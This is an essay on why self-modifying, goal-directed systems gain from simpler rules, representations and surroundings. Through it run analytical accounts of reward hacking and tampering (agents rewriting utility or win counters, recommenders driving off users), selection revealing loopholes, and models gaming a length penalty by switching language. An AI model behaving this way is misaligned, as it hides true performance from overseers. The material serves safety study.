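# Why goal-directed systems gain from changing their own rules to make goals easier to reach

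## Rules, goals and three ways to make success easier

A goal-directed system acts to bring about a result. For example, a chess program plays to win, and a machine in a depot moves parcels into the right bins. The AI researcher Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, described it as a system that attempts to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, and left open whether it uses neural networks, theorem provers or something else. Some of these systems can also change themselves. A chess program with access to its own code could replace a slow search with a faster one. It could also replace its test for winning with one that always comes out positive. Both changes make "success" easier to reach, but only the first can help the program win at chess.

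Such a system can be described by its rule, its goal and a measure of its success. The *rule*, which the technical literature calls a policy, determines the system's output in each situation. It can be a table, a program or a trained network. The *goal* ranks outcomes, and a *utility function* expresses this ranking by giving a number to each outcome or history. The *measure* is the record of success that somebody keeps, and it is called the *reward* when a training process uses it to judge behaviour. The measure can easily rise without any progress towards the goal. In Omohundro's example, a chess robot has the goal of winning games, and its measure is the number in an internal register that counts its wins. A short subprogram can raise that number without the robot playing at all.

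A system usually also has a *representation* between situation and output, which is the form in which it encodes its situation, options and rules. A sorter might represent a parcel as a full photograph or as a postcode. The *mapping* is the whole route from situation to output, and it is simpler when it requires less description, computation or information.

*Self-modification* is an action by which a system changes its own later rules, representation or goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models this formally. A rule is usually a function from the whole history of actions and observations to the next action. In the paper's model, each action has two parts, a move in the world and the name of the rule that will choose the next action. An agent that always names its current rule does not modify itself. In a second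 version, the agent picks its next utility function instead, which changes its behaviour indirectly. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification here. For example, the standard method Q-learning keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each situation. This can change how a program acts over time, but the program still follows one fixed procedure for turning its history into actions.

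An *instrumental incentive* is a reason to do something because it helps reach a further goal. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines one version precisely using causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. For example, a recommender that picks posts to get clicks can affect clicks both directly and by shifting the user's opinions. It has an instrumental incentive to control those opinions if, under every optimal rule, its choice of post would still affect expected clicks even if it could act only on opinions. Such an incentive is possible in a diagram exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable in question, to the utility. If that variable is the system's own later rule, the path exists for any system that can rewrite its rule and whose later actions affect how well it achieves its goal.

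The diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is, and other considerations can outweigh it. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Instrumental pressure*, imagines a paperclip-making agent that would gain 1,000 units of utility from dismantling a person but lose 1,000,000 for the killing. The agent refrains, but the 1,000 units still count in favour of any plan that gets round the penalty. Researchers disagree about how widely different goals produce the same incentives. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of the idea that these incentives are widely shared do not establish it in the strong form that arguments about power-seeking AI require. The case for a system changing its own rules requires only a weaker claim, that the change makes a particular goal easier to reach, or success more likely, in a particular setting.

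### The net value of a rule

A reasoner with free and unlimited computation would have no reason to prefer a short rule to a long one that is slightly more accurate. Real systems are *bounded agents*, with limited computation, memory or accuracy, and for them a rule has a price:

J = expected success − λ × cost

J is the net value of the rule. Success is a number between 0 and 1, judged by the system's goal. Cost is the time, memory or computation the rule uses per case, and λ (lambda) is how much success one unit of cost is worth. At λ = 0, only success counts. The formula simplifies one in Lieder and Griffiths (2020), *Resource-rational analysis*, a framework for explaining human thinking. They define the best mental shortcut for a person in a given situation as the one with the highest expected utility of its result, minus the expected cost of the time and mental resources it uses. Their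 λ is an opportunity cost, since effort used on one decision is not available for the next.

Other fields use the same formula with a different penalty. In *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Sims (2026) subtract a multiple of the rule's complexity from the reward. They measure complexity as the mutual information between situations and actions, which is roughly how much knowing the situation helps an observer predict what the system will do. A rule that always gives the same output has zero complexity. They trained simple agents to cross a grid with holes in it and another with a cliff along one side. Heavier penalties produced simpler rules and lower returns, but the agents still distinguished between situations near the holes and the cliff, where mistakes lose a lot of reward. For language models that reason step by step before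 answering, the reward typically combines a check of the answer with a penalty on long responses, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

### An invented parcel sorter

In this invented example, λ is set to 1 so that costs subtract directly. A machine reads labels and drops parcels into ten bins, and each bin should receive about a tenth of the parcels. The machine starts with 500 rules.

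| Arrangement | Parcels in the right bin | Cost per parcel | J by the original goal | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 rules | 95% | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Rewritten to 40 rules | 93% | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Senders print the bin number; one rule | 99% | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| "Sorted" now means "in any bin" | about 10% | close to 0 | about 0.10 | 1.00 |

The rewrite to 40 rules changes the *procedure*. It lowers success by 0.02 and cost by 0.17, so it is worthwhile whenever λ is above 0.02 ÷ 0.17, or about 0.12. Below that, computation matters too little to justify the change, and the depot should keep its 500 rules. A procedure can also improve without losing accuracy. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) describes a training recipe that cut the length of a reasoning model's output by over 70% while surpassing the accuracy of all previous baselines. The table also leaves out the work of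 making the change, which the system does only once. The gain recurs with every parcel, which is why Omohundro expected capable systems to be strongly motivated to improve their own algorithms.

Printed bin numbers change the *surroundings*. In *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself*, the cognitive scientist Kirsh collected natural cases of this, such as beavers damming ponds and chimpanzees leaving good nut-cracking stones where they crack nuts. Kirsh describes a task as a graph of states joined by actions. Some changes alter the graph, as when a tool adds a new move. Others leave the graph intact but reduce the number of mental operations the task demands, or the effort they take. Printed numbers are a change of this second kind, since the parcels and bins are the same as before and only the deciding is easier.

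Kirsh cautions that a change that helps with one task may be bad overall. For example, the handy stone may also attract predators. The sorter's J similarly leaves out the senders' work. If printing costs the senders more than 0.08 per parcel, the depot and senders together were better off with the 40 rules.

A system's surroundings include people, which makes this route less innocent than it looks in a depot. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away users who are hard to predict. They would call the second method a form of cheating in news recommendation, among other cases, but either method can produce the same accuracy figure.

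The last row of the table covers changes to the *goal or its measure*. The machine drops each parcel into the nearest bin, and the log shows a perfect score even though nine parcels in ten are in the wrong place. Similarly, the 2016 paper by Everitt and colleagues describes a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface that lets a typed command set its utility function to a constant 1. That agent has adopted an *easier goal*, which replaces the original and takes less effort to meet. Omohundro's subprogram instead corrupts the record by incrementing the register of wins. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured score without a matching gain in what the score was meant to measure, and *reward tampering* is reward hacking by changing the process that produces or records the score.

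These routes are not always easy to tell apart. Kirsh counts avoiding hard cases as a way of reshaping a task, as when a beaver passes over a difficult stream and looks for an easier one. Similarly, a sorter that turned away every parcel with a smudged label would raise its accuracy on the parcels it sorts. This would be a change of surroundings if the goal covers only the parcels the depot accepts, but a lowering of the sorter's standard if the goal covers every parcel that arrives.

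All these changes simplify the mapping, so we can't distinguish an improvement from a lowered standard by simplicity alone. "Read the number and use that bin" is about as short as "use the nearest bin". To find out whether a rule is an improvement, somebody has to count the parcels in the right bins, by the original meaning of "right".

Even when the goal stays fixed, shorter answers are a poor sign of success. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning model that initially scored 88.8% on a mathematics test, using an average of 5,553 tokens (word fragments) per problem. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for a short one. One run ended at 84.4% accuracy with 59% fewer tokens. A second run, with the same reward and a different random start, ended at 59.6% with 591 tokens. Its answers were much shorter, but it earned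 far less reward than the untrained model. At 59.6% accuracy, even the full bonus would bring the average reward on these problems to only about 0.78, setting aside a separate reward for correct formatting, while the untrained model earned 0.888 for accuracy alone. The definition of a correct answer had not changed. Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to the training algorithm, which rescales rewards within each group of answers, so tiny differences in length can produce very large updates.

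### Foresight and selection

The argument so far applies whoever rewrites the sorter's rules. Two different processes can create the incentive to rewrite them, and they require different precautions.

An agent may foresee the benefit of a change. To do so, it needs a model of itself that can predict how it would act afterwards, and a way to compare the futures that would follow. Omohundro had such agents in mind and expected them to study themselves closely before changing anything, partly to keep their goals intact.

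A training or selection process needs no foresight, because it only scores variants of a system and keeps those that score well. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* states that a pattern of computation in a trained network gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads to the pattern being selected. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives an example in which programmers give a program more computing power, the program reaches its goals more often, and training reinforces the related behaviour. The result resembles a plan to acquire computing power, although the program never made one. Lieder and Griffiths take the same view of people. They argue that people don't solve the net-value formula before making a decision, but apply rules of thumb from evolution, learning and cognitive development, which have mostly solved it already.

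Krueger and colleagues showed in an experiment that selection can make learners respond to an incentive that ordinary training does not. A learner had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction was normally zero for both. The experimenters added a loophole: a prediction above 0.5 for one of the numbers removed all the variation from the other at the next step. Using the loophole adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes a later prediction easy. Under ordinary gradient training, which adjusts the learner to reduce its present error, the learner came to predict zero. The experimenters then added an outer loop to the same training that periodically replaced the worst fifth of a population of learners with copies from the best fifth. Because the outer loop compared learners after the loophole had had time to reduce their error, it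 could lead to high rates of loophole use, even though the measure of error had not changed. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the system would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. In this experiment the incentive was present all along, and the outer loop revealed it.

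Selection can only keep changes that have already occurred. According to *The behavioral selection model*, many current language models probably finish training without certain reward hacks that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them. A planner can make a change that no earlier version of it made. But selection also includes no check on whether a change fits the designers' intentions. If some of the tests that score a coding model are wrong, a model that passes those tests as well as the correct ones will outscore one that only writes correct code, and training will favour it.

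The two processes can also combine, since training can produce a system that plans, and behaviour alone often doesn't show which process is at work. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) found that language-model agents sometimes break instructions for instrumental reasons, though relatively rarely and not necessarily as the result of strategic planning. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) suggests a way to investigate further. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. If a sorter that plans is told that misplaced parcels will now count against it, it should stop using the nearest bin at once, whereas a sorter that merely acquired the habit in training will continue until further training removes it.

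## Why simpler procedures pay when the goal stays the same

If two diagonally opposite corners are cut off an ordinary chessboard, 31 dominoes can't cover the other 62 squares when each domino must lie across two neighbouring squares. A program that looks for a covering by working with positions has 108 places where a domino could lie. It puts down one domino at a time, backs up whenever it gets stuck, and can't stop until it has ruled out every arrangement.

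A far shorter procedure ignores positions and just counts the uncovered white and black squares. The two missing corners are opposite, so they have the same colour, and the board starts with, say, 30 white squares and 32 black ones. Every domino covers one of each. After 30 dominoes, wherever they lie, only two black squares remain, and no domino can cover both. This procedure has only one sequence of counts to follow, and its answer is as certain as that of the full search.

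The colour count ignores nearly everything else about the board, which is safe only because the ignored details can't affect this particular answer. It can prove only that a covering is impossible, not that one exists. If someone removes several squares of each colour, in equal numbers, the counts still balance, but dominoes can't cover some of the resulting boards.

Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026), in *Apply All, Prove Once*, compared the two approaches on larger boards. They encoded each board as a logical formula that could be true only if a covering existed, and looked for proofs that the formula can't be true. Kissat, a general-purpose program for such formulas (a *SAT solver*), produced a proof of over 65 million steps for a board 20 squares wide. A proof designed around counting stayed below a million steps for boards up to 140 squares wide. It goes through the board column by column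 and tracks only the remainders of running totals after division by 3. Stating the repeated parts of the argument once and reusing them raised that width to 384.

Every proof of this encoding that uses only resolution, the basic reasoning step of these solvers, grows exponentially with the size of the board, so more computing power would only extend the search to slightly larger boards. The counting proof avoids this growth by adding new variables to the formula for the running totals, as well as by discarding detail.

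### Amarel's river crossing

In *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* (1968), Amarel reformulated one puzzle five times to see how each change affected the work of solving it. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. Wherever there are missionaries, on either bank or in the boat, the cannibals must not outnumber them.

Amarel's first formal version tracked each person by name and treated boarding, crossing and landing as separate actions. Six people and a boat, each on one bank or the other, can be arranged in 2⁷ = 128 ways, not counting arrangements with people aboard. Amarel then proved that if both banks are safe before and after a crossing, the boat is safe too. He could therefore drop the safety condition on the boat and treat a whole crossing as one move.

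The second change dropped the names, since only the numbers matter. Three values then describe a situation: the number of missionaries on the left bank, the number of cannibals on the left bank, and the side the boat is on. With N missionaries and N cannibals, there are 2(N + 1)² descriptions, or 32 when N is 3. A third version restated the puzzle as a proof that the far bank can be reached. This kept the search the same size but made the next step easier to express.

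That step used a symmetry. A valid schedule is still valid when run backwards with the banks exchanged. A program can therefore search forward from the start, get the other half by reflection, and look for a link between the two. The shortest solution takes 11 crossings, so the program has to find only five before it looks for the link in the middle.

For the last version, Amarel plotted the situations on a grid, with missionaries along one axis and cannibals along the other. The safe points form a Z, and the difficulty lies in getting from one stroke to the next, since moving along a stroke is routine. Amarel combined known sequences of ordinary river crossings into large moves between the points where the path changes stroke. The new space has at most 5 + k points, where k is the boat's capacity, however many people are waiting. For 100 missionaries, 100 cannibals and a boat for four, this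 cuts the number of descriptions from 20,402 to at most nine. Amarel reported a solution "with practically no search, regardless of the size of the problem".

The Z also shows why people find the puzzle hard. The sixth crossing is the only useful move available, but it looks like a step backward because it returns a missionary and a cannibal to the starting side. On the grid, this move visibly keeps the party on the Z's diagonal stroke.

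### Who finds the new representation?

Amarel found these representations by hand. He thought programs could carry out some of the later steps, such as exploiting a symmetry, but that very little was known about how a machine might choose the basic elements of a description. In the preface to NASA's *Proceedings of the Workshop on Change of Representation and Problem Reformulation* (1992), Lowry still described AI systems as usually limited to representations that their programmers had hardwired.

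By 2026 coding agents were making such changes routinely, at least where a computer can check the results. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) gave an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol sample formulas from 189 families and had it write a new SAT solver for each family. For the chessboard with missing corners, the agent's best solver detected the matching problem in the formula and replaced general search with counting. It solved all five held-out formulas, while the best of four competition-winning solvers solved two. Its score was about 356,000 times better. Much of that ratio comes from failures, which each count as twice the ten-minute time limit, but it still implies that the new solver took only two or three milliseconds per formula.

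The same agent did much worse on the same family when it had to write its proofs in either of two other formats. The solver for one format handled three formulas and the solver for the other handled one, which was little or no gain over the general solver. The successful format lets a proof add up inequalities directly, which makes a counting argument easy to write. That plausibly explains the difference, although luck may have contributed because each format had only one run.

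Green and colleagues found that, across all the families, the agents mostly applied known methods rather than inventing algorithms. Of the solvers, 41.3% recovered a graph from the raw formula and 38.6% recovered a circuit. On average, the best solver for a family scored about five times better than the best existing solver, including the time to check its answers. A general solver assembled from more than a hundred prototypes won the SAT track of the 2026 competition.

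Rewriting a procedure is worthwhile if it will be used on enough cases. A change that takes C units of time or money to make and saves s units on each case breaks even after C ÷ s cases. In this work, making a specialised solver cost $37 and took an hour and a half on average. In simulations that counted this time, when there were more than 2,000 formulas to solve, some form of specialisation was the best policy for most families on machines of every size tested. For small workloads, running an existing solver was usually best.

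One failure, in a family about colouring graphs, came from a single held-back formula whose variables had been renamed and clauses reordered, unlike anything in the agent's training examples. The specialised solver scored about 10,000 times worse than the general one, but would have scored 14 times better without that formula. In another family that failed, the new solver was 917 times better until the score included checking time, and then it was more than three times worse. It wrote proofs quickly, but they took a long time to check. Like the printed labels in the parcel depot, this moved work elsewhere and increased the total.

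### Stored shortcuts and the cost of checking them

Amarel's large moves are an example of a *macro-operator*, a sequence of moves that a system stores and then uses as a single move. The problem-solving system Soar uses a related method called *chunking*. When Soar has no rule that settles what to do next, it sets up a subproblem and searches for an answer. It then stores a new rule that links the relevant features of the situation to the result, so it can skip the search in similar situations later. A third method stores *control rules* for preferring or rejecting particular moves.

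The possible gains are large because search grows exponentially with the number of steps. With three moves available at each of 12 steps, there are 3¹², or 531,441, sequences. A control rule that always eliminates one bad move leaves 2¹², or 4,096. If the system instead stores one three-step macro, and four uses of it solve the problem, it has four options (the three moves and the macro) at each of four steps, or 256 sequences. But if the macro is useless for this problem, the system still has to consider it at all 12 steps, and the number of sequences rises to about 16.8 million, about 32 times as many as without the macro.

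Steven Minton studied a similar problem in the late 1980s, using a planner called PRODIGY. PRODIGY built a proof of why a choice had succeeded or failed, then turned the proof into a control rule. The rule is correct if the planner's knowledge of its task is correct, but it may still waste time, because the planner has to test repeatedly whether the rule applies, even when it doesn't. *Acquiring effective search control rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) states that a rule is worthwhile only if its cumulative benefits outweigh the cumulative time spent testing whether it applies. A planner that learns enough rules that fail this condition gets slower, which researchers call the *utility problem*.

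Minton's test puts a number on each rule:

utility of a rule = (average saving when it applies × how often it applies) − average cost of matching

Matching means comparing a rule's conditions with the current situation. Suppose a rule in the parcel depot takes 1 millisecond to match and saves 50 milliseconds when it applies, which is for one parcel in a hundred. It saves an average of 0.5 milliseconds per parcel before matching time is subtracted, so its utility is −0.5 milliseconds per parcel. Five hundred such rules would slow the sorter by a quarter of a second per parcel, even though each is correct and saves time when it applies.

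PRODIGY estimated these quantities while it worked and discarded rules that failed this utility test. According to *Book Review* (Zito-Wolf, 1991), which reviews Minton's 1988 book on the system, PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. With these rules, it solved problems two to three times faster in three test domains (stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a workshop). This was close to the performance of handwritten rules, and better than that of learned macros in two of the three domains. Removing either the utility test or the step that compressed verbose rules eliminated much of the benefit.

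Those gains are useful, but smaller than one might expect from the theory. Zito-Wolf pointed out that a rule that narrows the search at every step should give an exponential improvement, which the published data did not clearly show. The success also depended on the domains. Etzioni's *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* (1990) traced PRODIGY's success to nonrecursive explanations, which don't call on themselves repeatedly as the problem gets longer. It predicted that a program that analysed the domain in advance, without examples, could match PRODIGY in some cases.

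Testing a rule is also difficult because its value depends on the other rules present. Two rules that reject the same bad move each look valuable when tested alone, but once one is in place, the other only adds time spent checking whether it applies. Zito-Wolf noted a related problem in PRODIGY, where ineffective rules could dilute the savings credited to good ones. *COMPOSER*, a later learning program for planners, dealt with this by adding one rule at a time. It added a rule only after the rule had shown a benefit at a set level of statistical confidence. It then discarded its statistics on the remaining candidates, because they had been gathered on the planner without the new rule.

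Checking still takes computation. In Green and colleagues' study, 97.2% of the solvers included some test of whether a formula had the expected structure, and most of them quickly stopped without solving formulas from other families. One such test per formula takes little computation compared with the search it replaces, whereas PRODIGY's rules had to be tested at every decision.

### A price on information

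Minton's test penalizes each rule separately. Another approach, which Wu and Sims used on their grid-crossing agents, penalizes how much the system's output depends on its situation, whatever rules produce it. The exact solution under this penalty shows which distinctions a bounded agent should give up first.

Let p(s) be the probability of situation s, and π(a|s) the probability that the system takes action a there. Let U(s,a) be the utility of the result. The overall frequency of an action is p(a) = Σ p(s) π(a|s), summed over situations. The agent maximises

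expected utility − (1/β) × I(S;A)

where I(S;A) is the mutual information between situation and action, the average over situations and actions of log[π(a|s) ÷ p(a)]. A high β makes information cheap, and 1/β has the role that λ had in the formula for J.

To solve this, first hold p(a) fixed and consider one situation at a time. The agent must choose the probabilities π(a|s), which add up to 1, to maximise the sum over actions of

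π(a|s) × [U(s,a) − (1/β) log(π(a|s) ÷ p(a))]

At the best choice, shifting a little probability from one action in use to another must leave the total unchanged. That means U(s,a) − (1/β) log(π(a|s) ÷ p(a)) has the same value for every action in use. Rearranging gives

π(a|s) = p(a) × exp(β U(s,a)) ÷ Z(s)

where Z(s) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The frequencies p(a) must then agree with the behaviour they produce, and a computer can find them by alternating between the two equations. Each action starts with a weight equal to its overall frequency, and the situation adjusts that weight according to utility. In effect, the system has a habit and pays to depart from it.

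For a worked case, suppose that 80% of parcels are ordinary and belong on the belt, while 20% are fragile and need handling. The right treatment is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Solving the two equations gives these rules, with information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits):

| β | Ordinary parcels on the belt | Fragile parcels by hand | Right overall | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.8% | 97.3% | 99.3% | 0.46 |
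| 3 | 99.0% | 80.3% | 95.3% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 98.4% | 46.7% | 88.1% | 0.14 |
| 1.39 or less | 100% | 0% | 80.0% | 0 |

As the penalty on information rises, the fragile parcels lose their special treatment first because they are rare. At β = ln 4 (about 1.39), the rule stops distinguishing between parcels and puts everything on the belt. In general, the threshold is the logarithm of the ratio of the common situation's frequency to the rare one's. If the two kinds of parcel were equally common, the threshold would be zero, and the rule would distinguish between them less and less without ever treating them identically.

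Stakes matter as well as frequency. If the right treatment of a fragile parcel is worth 10, the best uniform rule is to handle everything by hand, and the system should keep distinguishing the two kinds of parcel until β falls to about 0.19. This fits Wu and Sims's agents, which kept making distinctions near the holes and the cliff.

Mutual information measures only one kind of simplicity and can disagree sharply with other measures. "Read the printed number and use that bin" is a one-line program that takes almost no computation, but its information penalty would be high because its output depends on the parcel as much as any output can. A rule that runs a week-long calculation and then always picks the same bin would incur no penalty. The penalty suits systems for which sensing or transmitting the situation takes a lot of resources. It is a poor guide to running time or to *description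 length*, the length of the shortest statement of a rule, which has its own problems, discussed later.

### An Occam's razor for action?

Each of these arguments includes a penalty for search, matching or information. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether a preference for simple policies could have a deeper justification, as the preference for simple beliefs does. He called this idea an "instrumental Occam's razor".

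The ordinary Occam's razor has a well-understood basis in probability. The probabilities of all hypotheses must add up to 1, so more confidence in one means less in the others. Under a standard coding scheme, short descriptions are also limited, and it makes sense to give them to the most likely hypotheses. But discovering that one plan is better than it seemed doesn't make any other plan worse, because expected utilities don't have to add up to a fixed total. An ideal agent therefore has no reason to prefer an elegant formula to an enormous table that leads to the same results.

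One reason simpler procedures help is that real agents have to estimate how good a policy is, and their estimates are noisy. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 policies on 100 cases each, and every policy has a true success rate of 50%. By luck alone, the best will appear to succeed about 66% of the time. Trying more policies makes this overestimate larger. Restricting the choice to simple policies, or lowering the scores of complicated ones, limits the error, just as it stops a predictive model from fitting noise.

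That is a good reason for caution with complex policies, but it seems to be the ordinary use of Occam's razor, applied to predictions of how well each policy will do. The protection also comes from having few candidates, so ten complex policies chosen in advance would be about as safe as ten simple ones. Machine-learning practice doesn't settle the matter either. Several leading reinforcement-learning algorithms, such as PPO, add a bonus for varied actions, which does not make a policy internally simple. Penalties on the size of a network's weights are also common, but mostly on networks that predict something, such as the value of a move.

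A second reply is that if a problem has no simple solution, a bounded agent probably won't find a solution at all. The agent therefore benefits from assuming that a simple solution exists when one does, and loses nothing when one doesn't. This is a reason to search for simple solutions, but not to prefer the simpler of two policies that the agent already has. Some problems also have long, messy solutions that are easy to build piece by piece.

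Short descriptions can also be useless in practice. If an agent's model of the world is simple, the best policy for that model has a description barely longer than the model, because it only adds "do whatever is optimal here". The rules of chess fit on a page, so perfect chess has a short description, but nobody can play it by following that description. A razor based on tractability would have to count the work of finding and running a policy, which would make it much like the net value J.

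The third reply is that planning can be treated as a kind of inference. The agent is uncertain about its future actions, assumes that things will go well, and works out which actions are likely given that assumption. If its prior expectations favour simple patterns of action, Occam's razor automatically applies to action too. The solution in the previous section has this form, with p(a) as the prior and exp(β U) as the evidence.

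The conclusion depends on a prior that needs justification. In the information-cost solution, the prior is a habit, and habits can be complicated. Assuming success can also distort a plan when luck is involved. An agent that conditions on having won the lottery may conclude that it probably bought a ticket, even when buying one is a poor bet.

None of these replies gives an ideal, solitary agent a reason to prefer a simpler policy. An agent that works with others may have one, because its partners can more easily check and rely on a simple policy. A bounded agent also has reasons, but they depend on its circumstances and don't all support the same policy. Noise is a reason to choose from a small set of candidates, and limited computation is a reason to choose a policy that takes little computation to find and run.

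### Making the surroundings simpler

With printed bin numbers, the parcel sorter needs only one rule. In the early 1990s, planning researchers treated such changes as an engineering option. Hammond (1990), in *Learning and Enforcement*, considered agents that impose order on a domain so that they learn better. Hammond and Converse (1991), in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, argued that an agent that stays in one place for a long time can create and maintain regularities as well as discover them.

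A 1995 paper by Hammond, Converse and Grass listed six kinds of stability. Some concern physical things. If glasses always go back in the same cupboard, nobody has to search for them, and if somebody keeps supplies topped up, a planner can proceed without checking that they are there. When meals and meetings have fixed times, the planner doesn't have to reason about when they will happen. A paper left on the desk reminds someone of the right plan in the morning. The last two kinds are closer to habits. One is meeting several goals together, as when people collect their post on the way into the building, and the other is using one standard plan for every trip to a conference.

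Each kind takes effort to maintain, so Minton's test applies here too. Putting a glass away takes a few seconds every time, which is worthwhile if it saves enough searching later. Someone renting a flat for one night has little reason to reorganise the kitchen.

Sotala (2016), in *Simplifying the environment*, proposed that simplification is a convergent instrumental goal, one that would help with nearly any final goal. The reasoning is that an environment with more interacting parts is harder to predict, so an agent in a simpler environment needs less computation to reach its goals. Sotala's examples include buildings with a controlled indoor climate and the layers of abstraction that let programmers ignore the details below.

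The examples vary in strength. Sotala cited people who buy insurance even when it loses them money on average. A commenter replied that ordinary risk aversion explains this, since a large loss hurts more than many small premiums, and that adopting habits looks like part of a general drive for efficiency. Sotala agreed that these were good points. Another example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which supposedly gave up points to make positions easier to compute. When the commenter asked whether anybody had observed this, Sotala replied that people had offered it as the reason for AlphaGo's narrow wins, but that he had seen no source he could cite in a formal context. The narrow wins would prove little anyway, because AlphaGo was trained to win by any margin and could have given up points just to make winning more likely.

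An agent with opponents can gain by making things more complex instead of simpler. A Go player who is losing will sometimes complicate the position, hoping that the other player makes a mistake. Sotala therefore expected an agent that handles complexity better than its competitors to maintain or even increase it. Encryption and lying also work by making the world harder for someone else to predict.

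"Simpler" here also has to mean simpler for the agent itself. Sotala noted that an AI trying to take control of the world might make the world harder to understand by destroying things that people have already studied well. A busy city has more working parts than a ruined one, but an agent can use existing maps and timetables to predict what happens in it. People often make their surroundings more predictable by adding structure, such as houses, so the incentive to simplify doesn't reliably lead to a barer world.

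In experiments, agents have learned to make their surroundings predictable when their reward favours it. In surprise-minimising reinforcement learning, which Glen Berseth and colleagues introduced in 2019, an agent keeps a statistical model of the states it has seen during an episode and earns more reward for states that are likely under the model. With no other reward, agents learned to clear rows in the video game Tetris, since a board that fills up keeps changing, and to avoid fireballs in Doom. The method relies on a disruptive environment, because an agent can earn a high reward by doing nothing if nothing happens unless it acts. Adriana Hugessen and colleagues later addressed this with an agent that switches between seeking and avoiding surprise, depending on how much it can affect the amount of surprise it meets.

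Those agents had predictability as their goal, so they aren't evidence that an agent with a different goal would come to want it. Robust predictable control, which Benjamin Eysenbach, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Sergey Levine published in 2021, comes closer to showing this. Its agents earn an ordinary task reward, minus a penalty for using information from their observations. The penalty covers only information that their own forecast failed to supply, so they can reduce it by forecasting better or by steering towards states that are easier to forecast. The resulting policies used much less information and coped better when observations went missing. Here predictability served the task, as in Sotala's argument, but only under a penalty that the designers chose. A stronger test would reward an agent for the task alone, give it a real limit on computation, and check whether it spent effort on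 tidying its surroundings.

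## How simplicity is measured and how the measure can be gamed

The formula for a rule's net value, J, subtracts a penalty, so the ranking of rules depends on how that penalty is measured. Three measures are common besides the information penalty in the previous section. *Description length*, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces an object, such as a rule. Leonid Levin's measure adds the base-2 logarithm of the program's running time. The third measure is the amount of computation, in steps or, for a language model, in tokens.

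These measures can disagree completely. Suppose a system has to answer a yes-or-no question about each of 1,000 numbered puzzles, and three invented programs all answer correctly:

| Program | Length in bits | Steps per answer | Length + log₂ of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | 500 | 2⁸⁰ | 580 |
| Search with a shortcut | 550 | 2²⁰ | 570 |
| Stored answers | 1,050 | 2¹⁰ | 1,060 |

Full search has the shortest description, but at a billion steps a second it would take about 38 million years per answer. The shortcut does best on Levin's measure, and the stored answers take the fewest steps.

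Levin's measure adds only 80 bits for those 38 million years, which seems lenient. The logarithm comes from a search that runs every possible program side by side, giving each a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of length. A program of length l that needs t steps finishes after roughly 2ˡ × t total steps, the logarithm of which is l + log t. The measure therefore includes the work of both finding and running a program, as a razor based on tractability must. But it assumes a blind search, and someone who already has the program only needs to run it.

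Another problem is that no general procedure can compute description length, because ruling out every shorter program would require knowing which of them never finish. In practice, researchers usually use the length that some compression method achieves, which is never less than the true minimum.

### Choosing the language

The length of a program also depends on the language it is in. The *invariance theorem* limits how much this matters. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

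|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

where K_A(x) is the length of the shortest program for x in language A. To prove this, write an interpreter for B in language A and put it in front of the shortest B program for x. The result is an A program for x, so K_A(x) exceeds K_B(x) by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. It doesn't depend on x.

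For an object billions of bits long, a constant of a few thousand bits hardly matters. For a short rule, the constant can exceed the length of the rule itself, and it doesn't stop a system that may choose the language from making the rule's measured length much shorter. Suppose a rule needs 1,000 bits in language A. Language B can be defined so that the program "0" means this rule, and any program starting with "1" means whatever the rest of it would mean in A. B can express everything that A can, using at most one extra bit, but the 1,000-bit rule is now one bit long.

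The theorem still holds. Any interpreter for B written in A has to contain the rule, so c is about 1,000 bits for this pair of languages. But c is constant only once both languages are fixed, and a system that designs its language after seeing its rule can make c arbitrarily large.

Renaming the rule doesn't make it run faster. Similarly, if a reviewer judged a coding agent's work by the length of the main program, the agent could move everything into a library file and leave one line that calls it.

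Switching languages can also defeat a penalty on length. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2025 experiment by MacDermott and others that penalised models for the number of words in their reasoning. The models learned to game the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Written Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a counter that relies on spaces would find very few words.

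### Paying for the dictionary

The *minimum description length* principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, makes the system pay for its vocabulary. In its simplest version, a *two-part code*, the total is

L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the length of the hypothesis or set of rules, including any new terms it defines. L(D | H) is the length of the data's description when the reader already has those rules, so it mostly measures corrections.

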